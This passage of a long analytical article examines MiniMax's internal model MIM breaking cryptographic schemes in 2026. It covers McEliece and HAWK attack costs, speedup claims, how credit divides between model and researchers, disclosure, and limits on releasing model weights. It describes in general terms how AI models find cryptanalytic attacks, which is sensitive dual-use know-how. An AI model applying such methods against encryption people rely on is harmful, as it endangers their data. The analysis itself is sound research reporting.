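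Their main result is a *distinguisher*, an algorithm that can tell a McEliece public key from a random matrix. One way to test whether dots on a sheet of paper lie on a simple curve is to leave one out, fit a curve through the others, and check whether it passes through the missing dot. It will if the dots came from a simple curve, but probably won't if they were scattered at random. Ghoshal and colleagues apply a similar test to the columns of the public matrix, using polynomials in many variables.

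The running time is *quasipolynomial*, roughly n raised to a multiple of log n. This grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than an exponential. Ghoshal and colleagues prove that their distinguisher works, whereas earlier distinguishers for such parameters relied on unproven assumptions.

Ivezic (2026), in *A New Classic McEliece Distinguisher Undercuts Generic Decoding*, reports that the new method would take an estimated 2^114 to 2^124 operations, depending on the parameter set, compared with 2^151 to 2^287 for information-set decoding. The best earlier structural method with concrete estimates needed at least 2^298 operations, so defenders of the scheme could dismiss it as slower than decoding, which they can't say of the new method. However, the new method would also need between 13 and 380 exabytes of memory, and the operation count excludes the work of moving that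 data.

A distinguisher does not decrypt messages, and the designers never promised that their public keys would look random. Ghoshal and colleagues also describe a way to decrypt messages, but part of it rests on assumptions they could test only on small cases. They never ran the whole attack on a binary Goppa code that met its requirements, because even the smallest such code leads to a linear system with about 2^27 unknowns.

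Other researchers soon tried to turn the distinguisher into key recovery. Vedenev posted an attack on 20 August. Six days later, Apon replied in *An Algebraic-Geometry Lower Bound against the ePrint:2026/1747 McEliece Key-Recovery Attack* (2026) that Vedenev had counted many equations as independent when they weren't, and that correcting this would push the cost for the largest parameter set above 2^1500 operations. Vedenev revised the attack in October and says that Apon's objections don't apply to the new version. Its estimated cost is 2^90 to 2^101 bit operations, again excluding memory access.

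The estimates still vary widely. In *Bit Operation Cost of "Holdout" Key-Recovery Attacks Against Classic McEliece*, Saarinen (2026) estimates that a related attack would take about 2^127 operations for the smallest parameter set and 2^137 to 2^145 for the others. The attack would need about 350 terabytes to 77 petabytes of memory. All five operation counts are below what NIST expects for the security categories the designers chose, but they depend on their own assumptions. Even 2^90 operations would take the imaginary attacker with 10^12 steps a second about 39 million years.

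The BSI now advises against new deployments of Classic McEliece, Ivezic reported in *Classic McEliece* on 2 October 2026. According to the website *The McEliece cryptosystem*, the agency had counted the scheme among its "most conservative choices" in 2021 and was still calling it suitable for long-term protection in 2026.

Existing users of McEliece have less reason to worry, at least if they combine it with another scheme. The VPN company Mullvad, for example, pairs it with the lattice-based standard ML-KEM, so an attacker would have to break both.

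MiniMax's keys add little to this dispute because they only show that structural attacks work on codes with a small t, which Hemmert, Saarinen and Vedenev had already demonstrated. No solved TII instance can settle whether the heuristic attacks still work when t is 64 or more, so that question remains open.

### The 43,400-fold speedup

高 reports a speedup of 43,400 times, comparing MIM's fastest run, which took 1.8 seconds, with the best record published at a leading conference, which was 9.2 hours for one instance. But those times give a speedup of 18,400 times (33,120 seconds divided by 1.8).

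Dividing 9.2 hours by 5.36 seconds, MIM's slowest time, gives 6,180, which matches the lower figure in 凤凰网's range. So the 9.2 hours probably belongs with the 5.36 seconds, and the 43,400 must come from a different comparison. If MIM took between 1.80 and 5.36 seconds in that comparison, the earlier solver took between 21.7 and about 65 hours.

凤凰网 mentions two points of comparison, the earlier public record and a system Anthropic ran on a GPU cluster. 高 attributes the 9.2 hours to a conference paper, so the 21.7 hours may well be Anthropic's. No account confirms this or gives the number or type of GPUs, and TechNode refers only to "existing implementations". An obvious alternative, the 64,000 seconds reported by the team that solved TII-248 before MiniMax, doesn't fit because it would be 43,400 times longer than 1.47 seconds, a time outside MIM's reported range.

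The missing hardware details matter because the 43,400 figure is a ratio of elapsed times. One program ran on a 64-core server and the other apparently ran on a cluster of graphics processors, which are fast at some kinds of algebra and slow at others. Without knowing how efficiently the earlier program used its hardware, nobody can tell how much of the ratio comes from a better attack.

The speedup depends just as much on which earlier solver is used for comparison. If MIM took 5.36 seconds to solve TII-252, it would be 70 times faster than Saarinen's laptop in elapsed time. But the laptop has 12 cores and the server has 64, so the speedup in processor time would be only about 13, which would still be a good result.

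### Mathematics or better code

The 6.59 figure allows a rough estimate of how much the mathematics contributed to the McEliece speedup. Ordinary elimination takes about N^3 steps, so if MIM reduced the number of equations, N, by a factor of 6.59, the work fell by a factor of about 286. If 6.59 is instead the reduction in the number of matrix cells, N fell by a factor of about 2.6 and the work by a factor of about 17.

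Even the larger saving, a factor of 286, explains only part of the smaller speedup of 6,180. The remaining factor of about 22 must come from better code, a faster machine or a mathematical improvement that 高 doesn't describe. For the speedup of 43,400, the remaining factor is at least 150. The 6.59 reduction is the best MIM achieved, so the code presumably contributed more on other instances.

Better code alone could quite plausibly account for speedups of this size. Researchers often write the first version of an attack in general-purpose mathematical software, because they only want to show that it works. The equations here involve bits, and a program written for a specific processor can handle hundreds of bits in one instruction. An engineer who rewrites a prototype this way can easily make it a hundred times faster without any new idea about McEliece.

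### HAWK and the lattice isomorphism problem

MiniMax's other speedup concerns HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that reached the third round of NIST's contest for additional signatures in May 2026. HAWK was attractive because it is fast, needs only whole-number arithmetic and has 555-byte signatures.

HAWK's security depends on a version of the *lattice isomorphism problem*. The problem starts with the simplest lattice, the grid of all points with whole-number coordinates. The grid is rotated and described by a set of long arrows that can be combined to reach every point. Someone who sees only the arrows has to find the rotation that turns the lattice back into the simple grid. This is easy to do by hand in two dimensions, but HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions meant for use, has 1,024 dimensions.

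The public key describes the lattice using the awkward arrows, and the private key in effect converts that description back to the simple grid. With the private key, the signer can quickly find a lattice point close to a target computed from the message, and that point serves as the signature.

Writing down a general lattice with 1,024 dimensions takes about half a million numbers. HAWK uses a module lattice, which has so much symmetry that a few polynomials describe it. The resulting problem is called module-LIP. The symmetry makes the keys small, but it also gives an attacker extra structure to try to exploit. NIST knew this, and when it advanced HAWK it asked for more analysis of module-LIP for the kind of number system HAWK uses.

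### Anthropic's attack and HAWK's withdrawal

Cryptographers were already making progress when Anthropic published its attack. At the Eurocrypt conference earlier in 2026, a group including Cong Ling presented a way to halve the dimension of a related problem. In June, Ling and others suggested in a preprint that an attacker could recover HAWK keys in polynomial time. Saarinen spent two days testing the idea with AI models. The critical step worked in 17 of 2,467 trials in dimension 8 and in none of 51 trials in dimension 16. Saarinen traced the failure to one of the preprint's unproven assumptions.

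Anthropic researchers Straznickas and Weis published the company's attack on 28 July 2026. Anthropic's model, Claude Mythos Preview, found the attack in 60 hours, with a researcher choosing the direction. *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (Constantin, 2026) puts the cost at about $100,000 and notes that no system in use was affected.

The attack reduces finding a HAWK key to the *shortest vector problem*, the task of finding the shortest arrow between any two points of a lattice. Saarinen explains that it combines two well-known symmetries of HAWK's number system to reveal a third, which depends on the private key. This hidden symmetry appears as a shortest vector in a lattice that anyone can compute from the public key. Known techniques then recover the private key from the symmetry. Saarinen adds that HAWK's designers knew most of the attack's components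 well.

To attack HAWK-512, an attacker has to solve the shortest vector problem a few hundred times in only 257 dimensions. The designers had based their estimates on attacks against the full 1,024-dimensional lattice. The best known methods take time that grows exponentially with the dimension, so the attack still takes exponential time, but it roughly halves the scheme's strength, from 128 bits to about 64.

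HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. They could have restored the lost strength by doubling the dimension, but that would have roughly doubled the signature size. HAWK would then have lost its advantage over Falcon, a lattice scheme whose smallest signatures take 666 bytes and which many people expected HAWK to replace.

### MiniMax's faster version

MiniMax started from Anthropic's attack and, according to 凤凰网, MIM optimised the algorithm to cut the solving time to 30 minutes on a single core. Anthropic's run reportedly took nearly four hours on 96 cores, though 凤凰网 does not specify the hardware for the comparison. On these figures, MIM's version would use up to 768 times less processor time (0.5 core-hours instead of nearly 384) but finish only about eight times faster.

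The ratio is meaningful only if both runs attacked the same version of HAWK. 凤凰网 doesn't specify the version, but the running times indicate that both runs were almost certainly on HAWK-256. A 4 GHz core goes through about 2^43 clock cycles in 30 minutes, and 384 core-hours come to about 2^52. Both are far below the roughly 2^64 steps that Anthropic's attack would need for HAWK-512. HAWK-256 is a deliberately weak version with a 64-bit security target, which the designers published for cryptanalysts to practise on. Halving that target leaves about 2^32 steps, which either machine could manage. Neither run is therefore a practical attack on a version intended for actual use.

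| Comparison | Earlier attack | MIM's attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TII McEliece, slowest time | 9.2 hours | 5.36 seconds | 6,180 |
| TII McEliece, as 高 pairs the times | 9.2 hours | 1.8 seconds | 18,400 |
| TII McEliece, largest reported ratio | At least 21.7 hours (implied) | 1.80 seconds or more | 43,400 |
| HAWK, elapsed time | Nearly 4 hours | 30 minutes | Up to 8 |
| HAWK, processor time | Up to 384 core-hours | 0.5 core-hours | Up to 768 |

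MiniMax reports speedups of "hundreds to tens of thousands of times". The HAWK result is presumably the low end of that range, which would mean that the company is counting processor time for HAWK.

The HAWK ratio may somewhat overstate MIM's advantage. A program running on 96 cores usually loses some time while cores wait for one another, which doesn't happen on a single core. If Anthropic's run used its cores at half efficiency, the real difference in work would be a factor of about 384. Anthropic also had little reason to tune its program, because its aim was to show that the reduction worked.

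凤凰网 calls MIM's contribution an improved algorithm, which suggests that at least some of the gain is mathematical, but it gives no breakdown like the 6.59 for McEliece. Anthropic's idea removed about 64 bits from the strength of HAWK-512, far more than MIM's 768-fold speedup, which is equivalent to fewer than ten bits. HAWK had been out of the contest for nearly four months when MiniMax published its version, so the faster attack changed nothing for the scheme.

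## What the model did and what the researchers did

Anthropic's model supplied the main idea for the attack on HAWK, and MIM found a faster version. Somebody at MiniMax presumably decided the problem was worth working on. Credit is harder to divide for the rest of the release, because MiniMax describes its results in much more detail than the work that led to them.

### The public statements

MiniMax writes that its research team used MIM to conduct "automated cryptanalysis". 第一财经, citing the company's WeChat account, adds that the work was systematic. "Automated" could mean that a researcher gave the model a problem and read its answer days later, or that a researcher split the problem into fifty steps and checked the model's answer to each before giving it the next.

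TechNode gives the most direct account of who did what. It reports that MiniMax said the findings "primarily originated" from the model and that the research team organised and verified them. "Primarily" implies that people contributed some of the ideas, but TechNode doesn't report which ones.

Press accounts sometimes give the model more credit than the company does. Faisal writes that the model "went after" peer-reviewed designs, as if MIM had picked them itself. MiniMax writes "we extended our scope", which suggests that people made that decision. 高 writes that in the Tier 2 tests MIM had no hints, only public papers and reference code, and had to find the flaws by itself. That description doesn't cover COLM, ARADI or the McEliece challenge.

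### The blind run and the reasoning traces

MiniMax uses the phrase "blind run" for only one result, the collisions in Waterfall-256, and doesn't define it. The phrase could mean that MIM worked without Fluhrer's theoretical attack from 2008, without internet access, or without human intervention. The first reading is doubtful if Fluhrer's paper was among the public papers MIM had.

All models tested on the benchmark are told, for every scheme, that an efficient attack exists. If MIM received this assurance, it therefore got no real information about Waterfall from it. The assurance does discourage the model from giving up, which matters a good deal.

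Some of the work on Waterfall was probably done after the blind run. A script that took an hour to find a collision would win the benchmark's game just as one that took 0.045 seconds would, so a model has little reason to speed up a working attack. Yet 高 distinguishes between the fastest time and a slightly slower "stable version", and MiniMax reports collisions for all of Waterfall's output lengths, although the benchmark uses the 256-bit version. Either MIM kept improving its attack unprompted or somebody asked it to.

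MiniMax also says that MIM's "independent reasoning traces" show it can analyse the underlying mathematics directly. A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while it works on a problem, including the ideas it tries and abandons.

Complete traces would be the best available evidence about who did what, because they would show whether a key idea first appeared in the model's working or in a researcher's message, and whether the model named an earlier paper before using its method. Papers are weaker evidence because a finished argument looks much the same whoever thought of it. TechNode mentions papers and code in MiniMax's public repository, but no traces.

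### From target to report

| Stage | Who gets the credit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | People | MiniMax's "we extended our scope"; 高 writes that the company chose Tier 2 |
| Finding the idea | Mostly MIM | "Primarily originated", in TechNode; for HAWK, Anthropic's model |
| Working out the mathematics | MIM | MiniMax's description of the traces |
| Writing the code | MIM | MiniMax and 高 credit it with optimising the solvers |
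| Running and timing the attacks | Unstated | |
| Verifying the results | People | TechNode |
| Checking that they are new | Unstated | |
| Writing the reports | People, at least in part | TechNode says the team organised the findings |

Choosing a target can be a large part of the work. For the NIST candidates and the public challenges, other people had already listed the targets. But COLM, SBC-VOLE and ARADI had to be picked from thousands of published designs, and at least two of them already looked like promising targets. Kim, Lee and Son had described a forgery attack on a variant of SBC-VOLE, and Dunkelman and Ghosh had found that ARADI spreads changes slowly. A cryptographer who read those papers and pointed MIM at the two schemes would have given it a good start. If MIM read hundreds of designs and selected the weak ones itself, it did considerably more than is claimed in the public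 statements.

MIM may also have taken the starting idea for its attack on ROLLO-I from the public papers on rank-metric schemes, which include the algebraic attacks of Bardet and colleagues. A model that has read those papers can start from their approach, although it still has to reduce the computation enough for the attack to run in a few seconds.

MiniMax is more specific about the coding. Its statement that "after patching buffer bugs in the reference code, MIM solved the underlying problem directly" implies that MIM repaired the LOCKER and ROLLO-I programs. MiniMax also credits MIM with the "systems-level engineering optimizations" behind the speedups on public challenges. 高 likewise says that MIM tuned the McEliece solver for modern processors, and that it came across the bugs in the candidates' code while studying the algorithms.

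A mistake is easiest to see in the novelty check. MiniMax calls the structural flaws "previously unknown" and the bugs "unreported", and establishing either claim requires searching the literature. MiniMax describes Blender-256 as unbroken, so whoever did the search for it either missed Klima's 2009 collision attack or decided that a theoretical attack didn't count. Such a search is tedious but doesn't require a cryptographic breakthrough, and a language model could do much of it, so we can't tell from the mistake whether a person or MIM was responsible.

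### What is missing about the runs

MiniMax's account of the Tier 2 tests gives running times for finished attacks but not how long MIM took to find them. It also omits the cost of the computation, the number of attempts and failures at each scheme, and the messages researchers sent to the model. TechNode and Faisal don't supply these details either. They could be in the eight technical reports, though TechNode describes the papers and code as material for examining individual results.

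MiniMax's HAWK attack builds on the one Anthropic published on 28 July 2026. MiniMax released its attack on 20 November, so the search for it took at most 115 days and could have taken only a few hours.

Another gap is the *scaffold*, the software around a model that runs its code, stores its notes, calls other programs and determines when to try again. MiniMax says it used the benchmark paper's setup for Tier 2. But the benchmark has no tasks for COLM, SBC-VOLE, ARADI or the larger McEliece instances in the form MiniMax attacked them, so somebody must have prepared that work separately.

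A scaffold can contain a lot of human expertise. If MiniMax's engineers had already written a very fast linear-equation solver and MIM only had to call it, the engineers would deserve much of the credit for the McEliece speedup, even if MIM wrote the rest of the attack alone. If MIM started with an ordinary compiler and wrote the solver itself, the same running time would be much stronger evidence of its ability, though the finished code could look identical.

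### Anthropic's sixty hours

Anthropic disclosed more about its work on HAWK and seven-round AES in July. Willison (2026), in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, gives the 60 hours and roughly $100,000 as totals, with the cost estimated at Anthropic's customer prices. 高 says the 60 hours were for HAWK alone and the $100,000 was the cost of a single result, so it isn't entirely clear how much work the two figures cover. 高 also describes tools that let the model write code, manipulate formulas and check its results automatically.

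The model cost $100,000 for 60 hours, or nearly $1,700 an hour. That suggests that many copies were working in parallel, or that the model had to reread a lot of text at every step.

Anthropic also published some of the researcher's prompts, which Willison quotes. In one, the researcher asks "why not do aes-128 r7?", meaning seven-round AES with a 128-bit key. Others include "no we don't want to change the targets" and "we are not looking for low hanging fruit". The researcher complains that the models tend to think the problem is impossible and don't try, so "they need a good amount of prompting". Willison concludes that the main human contribution was encouraging the model to keep going and find something worth publishing.

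None of the prompts Willison quotes contains a mathematical idea. If they are typical, the model found the attacks itself. But the researcher affected the outcome by naming a hard target, refusing to let the model swap it for an easier one, and rejecting results that weren't good enough. Even a capable model finds nothing if it stops after an hour on the assumption that AES is unbreakable. The researcher therefore supplied some of the persistence, and also had to know that an improved attack on seven-round AES would interest cryptographers.

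高 calls Claude a semi-autonomous research assistant in July, because people still set the direction, and presents MiniMax's release as the next advance. On the public evidence, the release is an advance in the range of schemes attacked, but not clearly in autonomy. MiniMax also seems to have chosen the targets, and no published prompts show how often its researchers had to push MIM to continue. Anthropic's disclosure is incomplete too, since the company selected the handful of prompts it published and could have left out a message that gave Claude more help. But readers can at least see the kind of help the researcher gave.

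### Agents that propose, people who judge

In August 2026, Olejnik and Naskręcki described a workflow that divides the work more explicitly. AI agents generate candidate attacks, and a researcher decides whether the evidence shows a break.

To make that decision when an agent reports that it has recovered a key, for example, a researcher has to check that the program used the full number of rounds, that the attacker in the experiment saw only what a real attacker would see, and that the key didn't leak through a file or a predictable random seed. The fake game in the early version of CryptanalysisBench showed that an automatic "success" message isn't enough.

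MiniMax said in its statement that its team organised and verified the findings, which fits this pattern, but it didn't say how many candidate attacks the team rejected. The same eight reports, for example, could result whether MIM produced ten candidates or a thousand. With ten, MIM would already be a reliable cryptanalyst and the team's work mostly a formality. With a thousand, the researchers' judgement would be essential, and another company with the same model but no cryptographers might have published mostly nonsense.

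### What MIM is

MiniMax describes MIM as an "internal-only research model", and the name is a label for this release rather than a product name. The description omits MIM's size, when MiniMax trained it, and whether the training included cryptanalysis problems. Such problems would suit reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for successful answers, because a program can check whether an attack worked.

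MIM may be a version of M4, the flagship model MiniMax released two weeks after it published the attacks. TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026) reports that M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and uses 66 billion of them at a time. Training and testing a model of that size takes more than two weeks, so some version of M4 almost certainly existed when MiniMax published the attacks.

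In its announcement of M4, MiniMax calls it "the most intelligent model we have ever trained". If that is literally true, MIM is either M4 in some form or a less intelligent model that could still be better at cryptanalysis. MiniMax also says it trained specialist models in 28 domains while developing M4 and later merged them. MIM could be one of these specialists, but the description of M4's architecture doesn't mention it.

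A report in the South China Morning Post is stronger evidence that MIM is a version of M4. According to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of the report, *MiniMax restricts some M4 capabilities and delays weights release over encryption-breaking concerns* (2026), MiniMax's head of AI safety said that an M4 model had broken several algorithms submitted to NIST. If that statement was about the attacks published in November, MIM is a version of M4. But it may have been about later tests in which M4 broke some of the same schemes, and the summary doesn't name MIM.

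CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026) treats M4 and MIM as separate models. It reports that MiniMax weakened the public M4's attack abilities and that MIM has no public weights (the files needed to run a model). The two could still have come from the same training run, with M4 restricted afterward for public release.

It is therefore unclear from the sources whether MIM is a version of M4, though the dates and the safety head's reported remark make a close relationship likely. Testing the public M4 on Waterfall-256 wouldn't settle the question, because the model could fail due to the restrictions or succeed by reading the attack code that MiniMax has already published.

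## What was disclosed, to whom, and who may use the model

MiniMax published papers and code for the attacks on the code-sharing site GitHub, in a repository that TechNode identifies as MiniMax-AI/Research. Anyone can download them, but MiniMax did not release the model, MIM, and nobody outside the company can use it without permission.

### What the repository contains

Faisal counts eight analysis reports with *proof-of-concept code*, programs that carry out an attack to show that it works. He doesn't say which results each report covers, and TechNode says only that the papers and code are for examining the individual results.

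Either some of the eight reports cover several schemes or some results have no report. MiniMax and the press describe attacks on nine designs or problems: Waterfall-256, Blender-256, LOCKER, ROLLO-I, COLM, SBC-VOLE, ARADI, the TII McEliece challenge and HAWK. LOCKER and ROLLO-I could easily share a report because they rely on the same decoding problem. But if each of the other attacks had its own report, none would be left for the bugs in ten other schemes' code.

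Readers need the code more for some results than for others. Anyone can check the Waterfall-256 collisions and the TII keys without it, so MiniMax could have demonstrated both results without revealing how it got them.

A private key for SBC-VOLE or ROLLO-I-128 doesn't prove that the attack works if MiniMax generated the key pair, because MiniMax would have had the private key from the start. A forged COLM message doesn't prove it either, since anyone with the key can produce a valid tag. To check these results, a reader has to generate a new key, run MiniMax's program without giving it the secret key, and see whether the attack succeeds. Readers also need the code to check the reported running times.

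A careful reader would want more than code. Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, require their AI agents to deliver every candidate attack with an exact *witness* (such as the two colliding messages), controls, code, the software environment and records of the run. A control is a test that the attack should fail, for example on random data. If the program reports success there too, it has detected something other than a weakness in the scheme.

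Olejnik and Naskrecki also report three targets on which they found no attack, and list them separately so that nobody mistakes them for breaks. MiniMax's announcement has no such list.

### Who can use MIM

MIM has no public weights and no API (a service that lets other people's programs send requests to a model). CoinLab reports that qualified researchers can ask for access by email, but doesn't give the criteria or an example of a researcher who got access.

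Outsiders can therefore repeat the attacks but not the discovery. They can run the Waterfall program and see within a second that collisions are easy to find, but this doesn't confirm that a model found the method in a "blind run". To test that claim, researchers would need to give MIM a design it hadn't seen, preferably one in which they had hidden a flaw. Access by email could make this possible if MiniMax let applicants choose the target.

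MiniMax also has not fully disclosed whether MIM tried to break encryption that people use, or what happened if it did. Experts who spoke to 21世纪经济报道 said that frontier labs should reveal whether they have tested deployed systems with their strongest models, and what they found. MiniMax says it ran MIM on Tier 2 of CryptanalysisBench, so MIM presumably attempted the seven production ciphers there. The company reports no success against any of them.

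The most likely explanation is that MIM failed, since a practical attack on even seven rounds of AES would have been the most impressive result in the release. But a company that found a serious weakness in a cipher people rely on would have good reason not to announce it, so MiniMax's silence doesn't establish whether MIM failed.

### Notice to the designers

According to Faisal, MiniMax says it notified the affected schemes' designers before publishing. He names no designer who confirms this and gives no date for the notice, so it is unclear how much warning MiniMax gave.

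The length of notice matters most when people use the product. Security researchers who find a bug in a web browser commonly give its maker about 90 days to distribute a fix before publishing the details. Waterfall-256 has no users, so early notice is mostly a courtesy.

The notice is still useful because designers know their own schemes well. Huth and Joux could start repairing SBC-VOLE, and maintainers could fix faulty reference code. A public reply from any of them would confirm that MiniMax gave notice, and might be the first specialist judgement on whether the attack is correct.

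Anthropic handled its November 2026 lattice results differently. It shared them with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) on 16 November and published them two weeks later. CIRG released its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day, so readers could immediately see what outside cryptographers thought of the results. CIRG says it welcomes such research by AI companies "with responsible disclosure of the results".

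CIRG is apparently the group described in CircleID's *Cryptographers Form Group to Advise on Disclosure of Cryptographic Breaks*. That group's 21 cryptographers advise on responsible disclosure and on communicating with the people a break affects. MiniMax could have asked such a group to review the attacks on COLM and SBC-VOLE before release, although this one was only just forming when MiniMax published.

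### Whether to publish working code

The main argument for publishing the code is that outsiders can check the attack by running it on their own keys. They then don't have to trust the model or the company, which has an interest in presenting its model's results favourably.

MiniMax's choice of targets strengthens this argument. A thief gains nothing from a program that finds collisions in Waterfall-256, because nobody relies on Waterfall-256.

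There was also a precedent from July 2026, when Anthropic published full technical details of its attack on HAWK, with demonstration code, while HAWK was still competing to become a standard.

Secrecy may not protect much either, if other people's models can find the same flaws. Two of Anthropic's models independently found the weakness in SpoC during the benchmark runs. This is limited evidence about what a rival's model would find, because models from the same company probably have similar strengths, but it suggests that anyone with a good enough model could find some flaws.

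The case for caution is that readers might misuse the methods. Because designers reuse components and several schemes may rest on the same mathematical problem, a technique that breaks an abandoned scheme might, after some changes, weaken one in use. The discoverer can't always tell in advance whether it will, and can't take the code back once others have copied it. Working programs also reduce the skill an attacker needs, especially when an AI model can help adapt them.

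Supporters of openness and people who favour caution can both cite HAWK, because MiniMax had a much faster version of Anthropic's published attack within four months. Supporters of openness can say that cryptographers learned how much computation the attack really needs much sooner than they would have otherwise. People who favour caution can say that other developers will improve a published attack just as quickly when the target is in use.

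Publishing the paper without the code would keep much of the risk and remove the easiest way to check the attack. A script for one scheme usually does one job, whereas the paper explains an idea that might apply to other schemes. Some programs are exceptions because they contain fast general-purpose routines that are useful well beyond one attack.

A better compromise is to let outsiders set a test. A cryptographer could generate a hundred SBC-VOLE key pairs and send MiniMax only the public keys. If MiniMax returned the private keys, that would prove it had a working attack without revealing the method. Such a test makes sense when people use a scheme and need time to replace it. The schemes MiniMax broke have few or no users, so the benefits of publishing the code seem to outweigh the risks.

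### The limits on M4

MiniMax was more cautious with its next model, M4, which it released in early December. CoinLab, citing the German site Dr. Web, reports that the company weakened the public version's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A full "cyber edition" is to go only to vetted research institutions. The Russian site SecurityLab likewise reported on 4 December that MiniMax restricted some of M4's cybersecurity abilities before release because testing had shown them to be so dangerous (*Китайская MiniMax создала настолько опасный ИИ, что он атаковал собственных разработчиков*, 2026).

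MiniMax has also delayed publishing M4's weights, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of a South China Morning Post report of 7 December. In its announcement of M4, MiniMax places the model at the "intelligence frontier of both Chinese and open-source models". This suggests the company still intends to publish the weights, because people rarely call a model open-source if they can never download it.

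The reports give different reasons for the restrictions. CoinLab and SecurityLab cite hacking, which mostly means finding and exploiting mistakes in software. The South China Morning Post's report, as AIAIAI.FYI summarises it, cites the fear that M4 could break encryption and includes the safety head's remark about the NIST algorithms. In the newspaper's headline, the safety head suggests that restricted, closed-source AI may be needed.

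So MiniMax seems to have linked the restrictions to cryptanalysis. It's less clear whether it meant the November attacks in particular, because the summary doesn't mention them. AIAIAI.FYI also marks the story as reported rather than confirmed, with one source.

Weakening a model's hacking skills may not do much to protect encryption. An attack like the one on ROLLO-I-128 depends on algebra and efficient programming, and MiniMax advertises M4's coding ability. A developer can remove malware examples from the training data fairly cleanly, but removing algebra would make the model worse at much else. That would be a good reason to withhold the weights as well.

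### Limits on other Chinese models

Moonshot, a Beijing company, had taken a similar step six weeks earlier. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, it said it had removed cyber-related material from the training data and reinforcement learning exercises but kept general coding skills. It planned to publish the weights by 4 November, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

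Moonshot also reported that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on its internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions. If the score is the share of tasks solved, the restricted model failed twice as many (19% instead of 9.5%) but still solved about four in five. It also scored higher than Moonshot's previous model, so the filtering slowed the growth of these abilities but didn't reverse it.

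Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This modest standard allows an open model to be very good at hacking, provided that another model is already better.

Developers of open models have to decide before release, because they lose most of their control afterwards. MiniMax can end its delay at any time, but it could not recall the weights once it had released them. According to AsiaOne, a company that runs its model as a service can monitor users, restrict access and update the safeguards, while one that has distributed the weights can do much less. Other people can also train a downloaded model further and may restore some of what the developer removed.

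DeepSeek, another Chinese developer of open models, announced on 3 December that it would set criteria for restricting public access to its flagship models. The News International's *DeepSeek sets limits on open-source models as global AI safety fears intensify* (2026) attributes the decision to fears of broad harm to society, which is a wider concern than encryption.

In October 2026 the Chinese government also proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware, and restrict exports of AI tools that help find vulnerabilities. AsiaOne reported on 24 October that the draft was open for public comment. The draft does not name cryptanalysis as a target, but it refers to the danger that such tools could bypass security protections, which might well include encryption.

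A day later, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reported that both companies could take their models abroad. An account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV said AI companies could continue commercialisation "as usual". The clearance came almost four weeks before MiniMax published its attacks. It concerned the use of models overseas, so it shouldn't be read as official approval of the attack code.

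### What OpenAI and Anthropic withheld

On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic published a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography. They said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause in the research.

MiniMax had done nearly the opposite with MIM, publishing the attacks and withholding the model that found them. The difference probably reflects the targets more than the companies' attitudes to openness, since Anthropic had published its HAWK code in July. The News International reported in early December that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were urging organisations to adopt more advanced encryption immediately. They would have little reason to do so if the unpublished findings concerned only abandoned contest entries.

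With MIM, outsiders can test the attacks but not the claim that a model found them largely by itself. With the restricted findings, they can't test the attacks at all and have to trust the companies and whoever has seen the evidence.

The US government may want tighter limits. The NSA was reportedly considering restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research. In response, Castro (2026), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that if researchers can't look for weaknesses, consumers, businesses and the government itself will be more exposed to attack. He defends responsible disclosure along with open research, so his argument is compatible with keeping a flaw secret while people replace the affected system, but much harder to reconcile with banning research into such flaws.

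## Outside reactions, and other AI cryptanalysis of 2026

MiniMax published its attack code so that outsiders could check the results. In the two weeks after the release, a few prominent researchers drew attention to it, but none of them seems to have published a check.

### Who responded

The best-known response came from an employee of Anthropic, a competitor. 凤凰网 reports that a verified Anthropic engineer reposted the announcement on X. Faisal writes that Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge "publicly noted the results", probably referring to the same post. Alpöge is a mathematician who had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude's help, on the day MiniMax published its attacks.

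A repost doesn't show that someone has read the eight technical reports. It means slightly more from an Anthropic employee, who might have objected to an obviously unfair comparison, because MiniMax claimed to have beaten Anthropic's solvers by large factors. But one employee doesn't speak for the company, and neither 凤凰网 nor Faisal quotes Alpöge on whether the attacks work.

Henry Yuen, a specialist in quantum cryptography at Columbia University, used the results as an example in a lecture. 高 links to a point about nine minutes into the recording and treats the mention as a sign of academic recognition. 高's article appeared on 26 November, so Yuen gave the lecture within six days of the release, which is hardly enough time to check attacks on nine different designs and problems. 高 doesn't report that Yuen tested any of them.

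The only outside specialist quoted on a particular result is the unnamed cryptographer who told 高 that nobody can yet say whether ARADI is completely broken. In the same passage, 高 writes that the test exposed a mathematical flaw and will push designers to build something safer, but doesn't make clear whether this is the cryptographer's opinion or 高's own. The comment is about what the attack would mean for ARADI, and 高 doesn't say that the cryptographer ran the code.

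### The missing checks

On 23 November, Faisal wrote that independent reproduction of the results "has not yet been established". That still seems true in early December. There is no sign of a published reproduction or a public reply from a designer, and no paper about the attacks seems to have appeared on the Cryptology ePrint Archive, where cryptographers post new research. Someone may have commented on a specialist mailing list without the press noticing.

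Two weeks is a short time for this kind of work, and some of the best-qualified reviewers were busy. Several members of CIRG, the cryptographers' review group, were already reading Anthropic's unpublished lattice papers, which were more urgent.

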